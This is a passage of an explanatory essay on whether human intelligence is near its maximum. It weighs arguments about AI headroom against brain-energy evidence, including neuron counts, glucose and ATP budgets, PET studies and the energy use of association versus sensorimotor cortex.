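# Is human intelligence near the maximum? Brain size, brain energy and the limits of thinking systems

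## What is being asked, and the basic facts about the brain

Human intelligence depends on a brain that weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on roughly 20 watts. Biologists who study brain evolution have long asked whether human intelligence is near a maximum. The same question now comes up in debates about how far artificial intelligence (AI) could surpass humans. Most of the disagreement comes from two arguments.

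The headroom argument:

1. The human brain is small and draws about 20 W.
2. Only part of that tissue and energy serves general reasoning, which means solving new problems across many subjects by drawing inferences and planning. The rest goes on perceiving, moving and regulating the body.
3. A physical system can be far larger than a brain, draw far more power, and give all of it to reasoning.
4. More matter and energy devoted to reasoning make for better reasoning.
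5. So a system could be far more intelligent than any human.

The efficiency argument:

1. Brain tissue is expensive to run, and food was scarce for most of our ancestors.
2. Natural selection therefore favoured brains that get the most useful computation out of each unit of energy.
3. After so long a period of selection, brains are close to the best that energy permits.
4. Something close to the best that energy permits has little room to improve.
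5. So human intelligence is near the maximum.

Machines can be bigger than brains. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, compared the brain's 20 W with a data centre's 200 megawatts, ten million times as much, in the company's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He also compared the brain's few pounds of tissue with a data centre's several million pounds of equipment. The fourth step, that more matter and energy produce better reasoning, is the one open to doubt. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says that adding brain cells indefinitely would very likely meet "a law of diminishing returns".

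The early steps of the efficiency argument have good support. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, says that humans evolved "to maximize information transmission per ATP spent", ATP being the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The weak step is the later inference that a brain that gets the most out of each joule has little room to improve. Efficiency is output divided by input, so a system with a thousand times the input can produce a thousand times the output without being more efficient. Most of the two arguments' premises about the brain could therefore be true together, and their conclusions contradict each other only if "maximum" means the same thing in both.

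### Four meanings of "near the peak"

It usually doesn't. At least four different limits are in play, and a brain could be close to one and far from another.

The biological limit is the most intelligence that a brain made of neurons (nerve cells) in a living animal could reach. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that our species has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", mostly because of wiring. As a brain grows, its connections lengthen and take up more of its volume, and signals take longer to cross it. Even if he is right, this does not establish a limit for a machine whose signals travel near the speed of light, compared with Legg's figure of about 30 metres per second in the brain. "Nearly" also overstates how close we are, since Hofman's own model puts the peak of processing capacity at a brain of about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the present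 size.

The efficiency limit is the most computation that physics or engineering allows per joule of energy. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) places the brain within about a factor of ten of this limit, given its size. A reader replied in the comments that a jet can travel less far per calorie than a bird and still get from New York to London much sooner, because petroleum is an easier source of calories than anything a bird eats. High efficiency also doesn't settle whether the brain is near its biological limit, since an animal that could find the food might carry a brain twice as large and equally efficient per gram.

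The physical limit is much broader. It is the most intelligence any physical system could have, whatever its size and power supply. None of the writers discussed below claims that humans are close to it. Even if humans were, they could still fall short of the best possible result at particular tasks. In chess, for example, perfect play is mathematically defined, whether or not any physical system could ever work it out, and the strongest human players do not achieve it.

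A task ceiling is the best result anyone could achieve on a given task, however intelligent, because of chance, missing information or perfect play. An attentive child can learn to force at least a draw in every game of noughts and crosses, and a more intelligent player can do no better against a careful opponent. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. People are at the ceiling in both tasks, but this is not evidence about how much better than a person something could be at physics. Being at the ceiling on an important task, such as forecasting elections, would be no better evidence, though it is tempting to treat it as such.

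### Who holds which view

Several prominent people have defended the headroom argument, all of them while writing or speaking about AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith writes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He lists the constraints on the brain (cell count, energy, communication speed, signalling frequency, memory capacity, reliability of parts, and input and output bandwidth) and notes that other possible systems escape some or all of them. As further evidence, he points out that cognitive ability varies a good deal among people and between species, and that machines already approach or exceed human performance at particular tasks. The variation among people is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that most people are below the best human, who might still be close to some limit.

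Asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible, Legg answers "absolutely not". In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (2025), an online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep, and copy themselves. They base the speed estimate on the fact that transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence for each neural pulse, it would still be about 10,000 times faster. This calculation concerns only speed, and it assumes that someone knows which operations to run.

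Cannell argues from the thermodynamics of computing that brains are near the efficiency limit for conventional hardware. He says he is not calling them optimal in a generic sense. Yudkowsky rejects even the narrower claim. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky says that biology is "simply not that efficient" and that an artificial general intelligence could in principle compute much more efficiently than a human brain. Hofman's argument that humans are near the biological limit concerns animals.

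Other writers look for the limit outside the thinker. The computer scientist Toby Walsh suspects that intelligence may have fundamental limits, including problems too hard for any computer. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that what a mind achieves depends heavily on its environment and culture, so improving the brain alone helps less than people expect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people already do about as well as possible at some important tasks, such as forecasting.

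### What "intelligence" means

The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. In the headroom argument, it means general reasoning, an ability that a person or machine can have more or less of and that excludes perception, movement and control of the body. Carlsmith's meaning is similar. He uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he expressly sets aside broader notions such as "achieving objectives".

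Psychologists who study test scores use a narrower quantity, the g factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the single statistical factor that best summarises this shared variation. It describes differences among people and has no natural zero, so "twice as much g" has no clear meaning. Nobody knows whether the scale continues above the highest human scores. In an exchange published on his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the psychologist Steven Pinker why g, if it measures something of abstract significance, should stop making sense well beyond the human maximum. Pinker accepts g as a variable that combines many contributors to the brain's efficiency, such as the thickness of the cortex, but considers "general intelligence" in the wider sense meaningless. If he is right about what g combines, it is doubtful whether g can be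 applied to a machine with no cortex, however intelligent the machine is.

The broadest definition comes from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. Because the reward in every environment has a maximum, the total has one too, but the definition doesn't show how close humans are to it.

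The question depends on how intelligence is defined. If it means general reasoning, the question is how much better inference and planning could become. If it means g, the question is whether a scale built on differences between humans extends past the highest-scoring human. If it means Legg and Hutter's measure, the question is whether better thinking still leads to better outcomes.

### The parts of the brain

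A neuron receives signals through a tree of fine branches and sends its own along a fibre called an axon. Each signal it sends is a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike may release chemical messengers that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. Cannell gives a lower count of about 80 billion neurons.

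The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Hofman gives its area as about 2,000 cm², so it would form a square about 45 cm on a side if flattened. The cortex and the white matter beneath it (the bundled axons that connect its regions) together make up about 80% of the human brain. The cortex handles the senses, voluntary movement, language and planning. Disputes about reasoning are largely about which parts of the cortex do what.

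The cerebellum sits at the back of the brain, under the cortex. It accounts for about 10 to 15% of brain mass across mammals and is best known for coordinating movement, although Hofman cites clinical and experimental evidence that it also contributes to thought. Its cells are tiny and very densely packed. Cannell counts only about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, and most of the brain's other 60 billion are in the cerebellum. Estimates of the share of the brain that reasons therefore differ greatly depending on whether they use weight or number of cells. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, is small and keeps the body alive by regulating breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness.

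### From kilocalories to watts

The brain is about 2% of an adult's body weight and uses about 20% of the energy the body spends at rest, according to Quanta Magazine. Gram for gram, it uses about ten times as much energy as the body's average. In infants, the brain's share of resting energy is closer to half. A demanding mental task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over its resting level.

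Physiologists usually give energy use in kilocalories a day, and engineers in watts. One watt is one joule per second, one kilocalorie is 4,184 joules, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so

1 kcal per day = 4,184 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 0.048 W.

Published figures for the brain's power use range from about 10 to 20 W. In *You're a Dim Bulb*, Zimmer (2006) traced the low figure to the French poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that the brain uses only ten watts. Zimmer asked Bill Leonard, an expert on human brain evolution at Northwestern University, to check it. Leonard calculated that 10 W is 207 kcal a day, enough for a brain of about 1,000 grams, which is at the low end of the modern human range. An average brain of 1,300 to 1,400 grams needs 250 to 300 kcal a day. Leonard gave this as about 15 W, but the same conversion gives 12 to 14.5 W.

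The estimate of about 20 W is high, probably in part because it applies the brain's 20% share to a whole day's food energy. A fifth of a 2,000 kcal daily diet is 400 kcal, or 19 W, which rounds to 20 W. But the 20% share refers to the body at rest, and many adults at rest spend nearer 1,500 kcal a day, a fifth of which is 300 kcal, or 14.5 W. Hofman uses 15 W, Carlsmith and Legg use 20 W, and Cannell uses 10 W. Of these figures, about 15 W is the best supported for an average adult.

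Whether the brain uses 10 W or 20 W hardly matters in a comparison with a data centre that draws ten million times as much power. It matters more for the claim that the brain is within a factor of ten of the efficiency limit, because a brain that does the same work on 20 W instead of 10 W is half as efficient.

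## What the brain spends its energy on

Almost all of the brain's 15 W or so comes from glucose, the sugar in the blood. Cells break down each glucose molecule in a chain of reactions that uses oxygen, and capture part of the energy in 30 to 32 molecules of ATP. Brain tissue stores very little fuel. Even a brief interruption of the supply can cause seizures, unconsciousness and the death of neurons (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*).

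Pumps in the outer membranes of neurons use the largest share of the ATP. They push sodium ions (electrically charged sodium atoms) out of the cell and bring potassium ions in, which leaves the inside slightly negative. This steady voltage is called the resting potential. When chemical messengers reach a synapse, channels open in the receiving neuron and sodium flows in. A spike, or action potential, is a larger inflow of sodium that travels along the axon. Neither inflow needs ATP, but the pumps then use one ATP for every three sodium ions they move back out.

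Restoring the ion balance takes most of the energy because each spike lets sodium in along the axon and at every synapse that responds. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that a spike in the human cortex travels along about 100 mm of local axon and reaches some 17,500 synapses, about half of which respond. Lennie estimated the total at 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, with the receiving neurons accounting for 52%, the axon for 33%, and the release and recycling of chemical messengers for only 9%.

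### The budget by function

Neurons use energy to send and receive signals and to keep themselves alive. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that signalling takes about 70% of the energy used in grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies, branches and synapses. Transmission at synapses takes 49%, spikes 9%, the calcium flows that trigger the release of chemical messengers 8%, and recycling the messengers 4%. Maintaining resting potentials takes another 20%, and housekeeping, such as replacing proteins, takes 11% (rounding brings the total slightly above 100%). In white matter, signalling takes only 18%, while resting potentials take 58% and housekeeping 24%.

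The equivalent budget for rodents has changed a good deal. An influential estimate from 2001 gave 47% of signalling energy to spikes and 34% to the receiving side of synapses. It assumed that each spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium, a ratio that comes from the giant axon of the squid. Later recordings from mammalian cortex gave a ratio of only 1.24. When Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, put the new ratio into the model, the share for spikes fell to 21% and the share for the receiving side rose to 50%. Jamadar and colleagues still give the older rodent figures, so the contrast between 47% for rodent spikes and 9% for human ones owes much to an assumption that no longer holds. With housekeeping included, the human budget and the revised rat budget look more alike:

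| Use of energy | Human grey matter (Jamadar and colleagues) | Rat cerebral cortex (Howarth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses, including release and recycling | 61% | 44% |
| Spikes | 9% | 16% |
| Resting potentials | 20% | 15% |
| Housekeeping | 11% | 25% (assumed) |

Both budgets are models. Researchers use measurements of cell size, ion flows and firing rates to calculate how much ATP each process should need, then compare the total with the tissue's measured energy use. For rat cortex, Howarth and colleagues calculate 27.2 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, which is below the measured range of 33 to 50. They think housekeeping is the most likely reason for the shortfall, since published estimates of its share range from 25% to 50% of the total. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, cites a signalling share of 60 to 80% for the human brain as a whole, but advises caution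 because he suspects that the usual estimates understate the energy neurons use to constantly rebuild themselves from new proteins.

The definition of "signalling" also varies. Howarth and colleagues include resting potentials, and by that definition human grey matter would spend about 90% of its energy on signalling. The choice matters even more in the cerebellum. In the rat, resting potentials account for 54% of the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy, because its tiny granule cells receive few inputs but have very long axons to keep charged.

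### Computation and communication

*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) divides the energy differently. It defines computation as a single neuron combining its roughly 2,000 to 2,500 inputs and reaching the point of firing, and communication as the spikes and other costs of getting the result to distant neurons. A preprint of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, assigns 0.1 W to computation in the cortex and 3.5 W to long-distance communication, which gives the ratio of 35. Both figures are for energy supplied by ATP. They can't be compared directly with the brain's 15 W of glucose, because part of the energy in glucose turns to heat before any ATP forms.

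The result depends heavily on the method and on how computation is defined. The first version of the preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), estimated that computation uses 0.2 W and communication just over 20 times as much. An earlier analysis by Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) separated computation from communication within the individual neuron and concluded that communication accounts for 99.998% of the energy used, about 50,000 times as much as computation.

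Levy and Calvert's definition of computation suits their question, which was how many bits a neuron processes per joule, but it is a poor definition for studying reasoning. They found that a neuron needs about a hundred million times the least energy that physics allows. But one cortical neuron can't solve a problem, and neurons that never exchanged results wouldn't reason at all. Counting that exchange as part of the computation raises the audit's figure from 0.1 W to 3.6 W, so it would be wrong to cite 0.1 W as the power that human thought requires. The audit does support the claim that the cortex uses far more energy to move signals around than to combine them.

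### How many neurons can be active at once

Lennie used his estimate of the cost of a spike to work out how many spikes the human cortex can afford:

1. The cortex weighs about 475 g and uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule, that gives 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute.
2. About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, drives the sodium pumps.
3. Maintaining resting potentials takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ a minute for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause.
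4. Reversing the flows from one spike takes 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons.

The average neuron can therefore fire at

3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second,

or about once every six seconds. Neurons that are busy with a task fire much faster than this. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, which is a rate of 50 a second, the cortex can support one in only 1 neuron out of 312 at any moment, and then only if all the others stay silent.

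Lennie also tried extreme assumptions under which spikes need less energy or the cortex has more of it. The average rate rose to 0.94 spikes a second, enough for about 1 neuron in 53 to be strongly active at once. Lennie gave only 13% of cortical energy to spikes and their effects. If the true share is nearer 70%, as the budget from Jamadar and colleagues suggests, his method yields almost 0.9 spikes a second and about 1 strongly active neuron in 60. The figure of 1 in 312 is probably too low, but the conclusion that only a few per cent of cortical neurons can be strongly active together still holds. Which neurons are active changes from moment to moment, so this does not mean that people leave most of their brains unused.

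Energy keeps neurons firing far below the rate at which they would transmit the most information. According to Quanta Magazine, that rate is about 250 spikes a second, whereas the rate that transmits the most information per ATP is below 10. The magazine puts the actual average at 4 a second. Howarth and colleagues assume the same value for rat cortex, and it is well above any rate in Lennie's calculation for humans.

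Much of the cortex's energy use is fixed, so firing rates could rise by a much larger factor than energy use. Lennie calculated that a tenfold rise in the average firing rate would need only a little more than twice the energy. This suggests that a brain with more energy could do somewhat more, though thinking need not increase in proportion to the number of spikes. In the models of energy-efficient coding that Lennie cites, the best fraction of active neurons is 1 to 4%, and beyond that point each additional spike carries less information for the energy it uses.

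### What a mental task adds

Positron emission tomography (PET) can measure how much glucose a living brain uses. Researchers inject a slightly altered form of glucose, called FDG, that carries a radioactive fluorine atom. Cells take up FDG and begin to break it down like ordinary glucose, but they can't get past an early step, so it stays trapped in the tissue. The fluorine gives off particles called positrons, which allow the scanner to locate the FDG. Tissue that uses more glucose collects more FDG.

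Older PET studies produced one image of all the FDG that had built up since the injection. A newer version, functional PET, follows uptake over time with a resolution of less than a minute. Neither version measures ATP, because FDG stops at the start of glucose breakdown and most of a glucose molecule's ATP comes from the later steps that use oxygen.

In early experiments volunteers looked at a flickering checkerboard, and glucose use rose sharply in the visual cortex. Lennie cites increases of about 50% when people went from darkness or closed eyes to rich visual input. Later studies found local increases during memory, language and more complex tasks. Other regions became less active at the same time, especially the default mode network, a group of areas that are busier when people have no set task. Across the whole brain the difference was therefore small, hence the figure of about 5%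 that Jamadar and colleagues give for the task-evoked cost, the extra energy the brain uses during a mental task compared with rest. They give the brain's power as about 17 W, so the task adds

0.05 × 17 W = 0.85 W.

Making the task harder changes little. In a study that combined PET with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen, brain networks reorganised mostly when volunteers went from rest to the easy level of the task, and only slightly more when they moved to the difficult level.

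The 5% figure is an accepted round number, not a precise measurement. A preprint, *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), found only a few studies that reported glucose use for the whole brain, with results ranging from no significant change to a rise of about 10%. A 10% rise would add 1.7 W. Most of these studies tested vision, so their results may not apply to hours of difficult mathematics. However, the available evidence on hard thinking also suggests that it uses little extra energy. When researchers measured professional chess players in a laboratory, the players used no significantly more energy during a match than when sitting at rest. This casts doubt on the popular story that players burn 6,000 kcal a day at tournaments. If tournament players do lose weight, stress is a more likely cause than thinking.

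### What the resting brain is doing

Physiologists have long known that mental work adds little to the brain's energy use. Hans Berger, who introduced electrical recording of the human brain in 1929, thought it added only a little to activity that never stops. Raichle builds a theory of the brain on this fact. He thinks most experiments reveal only a small part of what the brain does, because they treat it as an organ that reacts to events. In his view, the brain mainly runs on intrinsic activity, which is ongoing activity that no particular task produces and that serves to interpret, respond to and predict events. He calls the large, steady energy use behind it the brain's "dark energy".

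His main evidence is that the brain uses far more energy at rest than a task adds. He also points to how little visual information reaches the cortex. The eye receives about 10¹⁰ bits a second, but only about 10⁶ leave the retina and about 10⁴ reach the layer of the visual cortex where the signals arrive. Fewer than 10% of the synapses in that layer carry incoming visual information, so the brain must supply the rest of what we see.

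Resting activity is also well organised. Activity in brain regions that work together during tasks rises and falls together at rest, and in anaesthetised cats the visual cortex spontaneously produces patterns that closely resemble its responses to images.

Raichle makes a good case that resting activity does something useful, but he doesn't show that it is thinking. His own observation that the coordinated patterns persist in sleep and under anaesthesia counts against that, and he concludes from it that daydreaming is unlikely to be their main cause. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault told Quanta Magazine that the brain uses most of its energy to manage the body and find its way through a complicated environment. He suspects that most of the energy used at rest goes on prediction, which lets the brain send resources where the body will need them.

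### Does thinking need only 5% of the brain's energy?

It is tempting to conclude from these studies that thinking takes 5% of the brain's energy and everything else takes 95%. If so, a brain that did nothing but think could do twenty times as much of it on the same power. This would be very strong support for the headroom argument, but the conclusion does not follow, because it confuses an added cost with a total cost. PET studies compare two states:

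energy during a task = energy at rest + task-evoked cost

The 5% is only the extra energy the brain uses while reasoning. The total energy that reasoning requires is what a brain would save if it lost the ability to reason but kept all its other abilities. Similarly, the extra fuel an airline burns for one more passenger is a small part of the fuel the flight uses.

One problem is that people at rest may already be reasoning. A volunteer lying in a scanner with nothing to do may plan dinner or go over an argument from last week, and both involve reasoning. When researchers subtract the resting scan from the task scan, they also subtract the brain activity that reasoning produced.

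Circuits also use energy between tasks. A neuron that will soon be needed must keep its resting potential and synapses in working order, and it can't simply fall silent. Jamadar and colleagues cite modelling work in which a brain with much less background activity would respond slowly when a task began. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* adds evidence from hungry mice, whose visual cortex neurons fire as many spikes as before but save energy by holding their resting potentials less steady. The same preprint cites evidence that spontaneous spikes probably keep harmful molecules from building up in the cells.

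The net change in the brain's energy use also understates the increase in some regions when others use less. Suppose one region uses 2 W at rest and 2.5 W during a task, while another drops from 2 W to 1.6 W. The whole brain uses only 0.1 W more, although the first region uses 0.5 W more.

Most of the remaining 95% shouldn't be credited to reasoning either, because some of it keeps cells alive and some serves the senses, movement and the regulation of the body. Reasoning must use more energy in total than the increase evoked by a task, but comparisons between rest and task can't establish how much more. That requires knowing which regions do the reasoning and how much energy they use in total, including at rest, when regions that support complex thought already use more than sensory and motor ones.

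The 5% figure answers a different question: how much energy a person saves by not concentrating. At 17 W the brain uses about 350 kcal a day, and 5% of that is about 18 kcal. Zahid Padamsey pointed out to Quanta Magazine that twenty days of constant focus would use up an extra day's worth of brain energy, which could matter to people who were short of food. That assumes they concentrate around the clock, and at eight hours a day it would take sixty days.

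People therefore cannot put much more power into a hard problem than into an easy one. They can spend longer on the hard one, or direct the same energy to different regions, but the brain's total power hardly changes.

### Does mental effort cost energy?

Concentrating takes little energy, yet people strongly dislike it. In the N-back task, a standard memory test, volunteers see a stream of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They give up money, and some accept physical pain, to avoid the hardest levels. Padamsey attributes this to food scarcity, which left us with a tendency to feel tired before we have used much energy, even when we have the calories to continue.

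*Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* argues nearly the opposite. The resting brain uses almost as much energy as the working brain, so thinking less would save little energy, and there has been little selection pressure against thinking. This would help explain why animals explore and people do crosswords for no reward. The preprint allows for exceptions, since learning an entirely new skill seems to take more energy than practising an old one, and highly unpredictable images raise oxygen use in the regions that process them by about 10% compared with predictable ones. It also accepts that evolution has made the brain very energy-efficient, and argues that this is why thinking takes so little extra energy.

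*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) compares three explanations. The first is that demanding tasks compete for the same limited mental resources, so working on one means giving up the chance to do something else. The second is that effort depends on how far a person must revise their expectations before responding, and the third is that it depends on the energy needed to push the brain into states it doesn't easily reach. The second and third ultimately rest on metabolism, but the first does not. However, people absorbed in a difficult task often report little effort, so the feeling of effort can't simply reflect energy use.

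Otto and colleagues also state that about 20% of the brain's energy varies with mental demand, four times the usual figure. Both figures could be right if the 20% is energy use that shifts between regions while the total stays nearly constant, and Otto and colleagues do describe these costs as local. Still, the difference shows that estimates of how the brain spends its energy are unsettled.

In a paper described in Bielefeld University's *Thinking Takes Energy* (2025), the philosophers of science Philipp Haueis and David Colaço argue that psychologists should reject any model of thought that needs more energy than the brain can supply. This is compatible with mental effort adding little to the brain's energy use, because the limit applies to the brain's total power.

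The most interesting evidence on whether human intelligence is near its maximum comes from flies and mice. Otto and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers raised the energy output of mitochondria, the structures that make most of a cell's ATP, in circuits that store memories. The animals' long-term memory improved. Those circuits apparently had too little energy to perform at their best, as one would expect if evolution had favoured saving energy over ability. Nobody has shown the same effect for reasoning, or in humans.

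## How much of the brain serves reasoning rather than sensing and moving

The total resources that reasoning uses depend on how much of the brain does it, and that share differs greatly depending on whether it is measured by weight, number of neurons or energy use.

### The brain by weight, neurons and energy

The most widely used neuron counts come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. They break brain tissue down in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remain, stain the nuclei, count a sample under a microscope, and check what fraction carries a protein that marks neurons. Herculano-Houzel reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that an adult man's brain of about 1.5 kg contains 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells.

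Energy use by region is harder to establish. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) compared neuron counts with glucose use in six species, from mice to humans. Neuron counts varied more than a thousandfold between species, but glucose use per neuron varied by only about 40%. The energy figures below for the cortex and cerebellum are her average glucose use per neuron in each region multiplied by the human neuron counts. The figures for the rest of the brain come from subtraction.

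| Part of the brain | Mass | Neurons | Glucose use (micromoles per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 1,233 g (82%), with white matter | 16 billion (19%) | 240 (51%), grey matter only |
| Cerebellum | 154 g (10%) | 69 billion (80%) | 60 (13%) |
| Rest, including the brainstem | 121 g (8%) | about 1 billion (1%) | 168 (36%), with cerebral white matter |
| Whole brain | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 468 |

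Cerebral white matter is included with the cortex in the mass column but with the rest of the brain in the energy column. This is partly why the rest of the brain, the smallest part by weight, seems to use more than a third of the energy.

An average cortical neuron uses about 17 times as much glucose as an average cerebellar neuron, so the cerebellum uses only about an eighth of the brain's energy even though it holds four-fifths of the neurons.

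None of these columns measures reasoning. Mass includes a lot of wiring, and a neuron count treats a tiny cerebellar cell the same as a cortical cell with thousands of inputs. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in its cerebellum (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014, *The elephant brain in numbers*). Energy is the most useful measure for comparing brains with machines because it applies to both, although it includes the energy used to keep cells alive.

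The well-known neuron counts are also uncertain, though the proportions are more certain than the totals. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion, and puts the range of estimates at 61 to 99 billion. Older methods gave much higher totals, with 21 to 26 billion neurons in the cortex and 101 billion in the cerebellum, but the cortex still had 17 to 20% of the neurons.

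The energy shares are rougher because the average for a cortical neuron has a standard deviation of about a third, and the figure of 240 is estimated from several species rather than measured directly in the human cortex. Lennie's figures for the human cortex give 190, or 41% of the whole.

Estimates of the cerebellum's share of the brain's energy use depend on whether researchers measure glucose or oxygen. PET studies find that the cerebellum uses less glucose than the cortex, but *Oxygen extraction fraction is not uniform in human brain* reports that it uses more oxygen. The two results should roughly agree, since the brain burns most of its glucose with oxygen. They may differ because FDG, the radioactive stand-in for glucose, understates glucose use in the cerebellum. The figure of 13% may therefore be too low.

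The absolute values are even less reliable than the shares. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the whole human brain uses 516 kcal a day, or 25 W, which is well above the usual estimates. Applying the shares to a total of 15 W is safer.

### Sensorimotor and association cortex

By an upper estimate, the whole cortex uses half of the brain's energy, but much of the cortex isn't used for reasoning. Sensorimotor cortex mainly processes sensory information or controls movement. It includes the visual cortex at the back of the head, the auditory cortex at the sides, and two neighbouring strips near the top that handle movement and touch.

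The remaining areas make up the association cortex, which combines signals from several sources. According to *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution*, its most integrative parts lie where several streams of information meet, farthest from the primary sensory and motor areas in the cortex's hierarchy. These parts also expanded most in human evolution, and imaging studies associate them with high-level thought.

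De Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues (2023) note in *From fossils to mind* that the number of distinct cortical areas varies little among monkeys, apes and humans, and that macaques have counterparts of human prefrontal areas. This expansion therefore did not add a new reasoning organ to an ape's brain. Modern measurements show that the human prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes, is not unusually large for a brain of our size, contrary to earlier belief. However, one area near the very front may contain relatively more neurons in humans than in other primates.

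The human cortex doesn't hold an unusually large share of the brain's neurons either. Its share is 19%, about the same as in several other primates, rodents and insect-eating mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the ratio of cortical neurons to neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum is as expected for a primate, and some other primates have a higher ratio. Humans do have far more neurons in total than other primates. A greater ability to reason therefore need not come from using a larger share of the brain's neurons for reasoning.

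How much of the cortical surface counts as association cortex depends on how strictly one defines sensorimotor cortex. For instance, areas next to the primary visual cortex deal mostly with vision, although they respond to more complicated features. A strict definition excludes them, which makes the association cortex look larger.

### Do the thinking regions use more energy?

If association cortex used much more energy than its size suggests, its share of the cortical surface would understate its share of energy use. Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023), in *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, looked for such differences in energy use in 30 healthy people at two centres. Some were scanned twice, giving 47 usable datasets. The volunteers rested in a combined PET and functional MRI scanner, which measured glucose use and brain activity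 at the same time.

For each of about 12,000 points in the cortex, the team calculated how strongly its activity rose and fell together with activity at all the other points. They call this the degree of functional connectivity. They then fitted a straight line for each person:

glucose use = baseline + β × connectivity + remainder

Here β is the extra glucose use associated with each extra unit of connectivity. Well-connected points tended to use more glucose. The remainder is how much more or less glucose a point uses than its connectivity predicts, and the study treats it as the energy used for signalling.

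The remainder was high in frontal and parietal networks and low in sensory and motor ones. Across the group, 24.1% of cortical regions used significantly more energy than predicted, and 28.7% used significantly less. Networks that link the frontal and parietal lobes accounted for up to 78% of the regions that used more, and sensory and motor networks for up to 75% of those that used less. The largest difference was 67%.

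The 67% figure probably compares the extremes. The remainders ranged up to about 25% above or below the average rate of glucose use, and 1.25 ÷ 0.75 = 1.67. A typical association region would then differ from a typical sensory region by much less than 67%.

The team also compared their map with one showing how much each region has expanded between chimpanzees and humans. More expanded regions tended to have higher costs, but the correlation was only 0.30, so expansion accounts for about 9% of the variation. The correlation was barely significant (p = 0.047) after the team accounted for similarities between neighbouring regions, and it fell just short of significance (p = 0.053) when they removed outliers. They add that differences between living humans and chimpanzees reflect changes in both lineages since their common ancestor.

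Castrillon and colleagues point to neuromodulators, such as serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, as the cause. These chemicals act slowly and widely to adjust how excitable circuits are, whereas faster messengers carry individual signals. Maps of 19 receptors and transporters, mostly for neuromodulators, accounted for 86% of the variation in energy use across the cortex. The regions with the most neuromodulator activity also tend to be more active in memory and reading tasks than in simple sensing and moving.

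This doesn't mean association cortex uses 67% more energy per gram, because a well-connected sensory area can use a lot of glucose and still have a low remainder. *Quantitative Cortex‐Based Mapping With Hybrid 18F‐FDG‐PET/MR Images in MRI‐Negative Epilepsy* measured total uptake in healthy volunteers and found the highest level in an upper part of the frontal lobe, followed by the auditory, visual and motor cortex. The tip of the temporal lobe, usually classed as association cortex, had only about half the uptake of the cerebellar cortex. The size of a remainder also depends on how well the model predicts normal use. Connectivity explains less than a fifth of the variation within a typical person's cortex (average correlation 0.42), whereas *Bridging glucose metabolism and intrinsic functional organization of the human cortex* used broader patterns of shared activity and explained about 70%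 of the variation in group averages.

For a power estimate, it is reasonable to assume that a gram of association cortex uses about as much energy as an average gram of cortex. The correction for the regions that use the most energy per gram would be at most about a quarter.

### Which regions reasoning depends on

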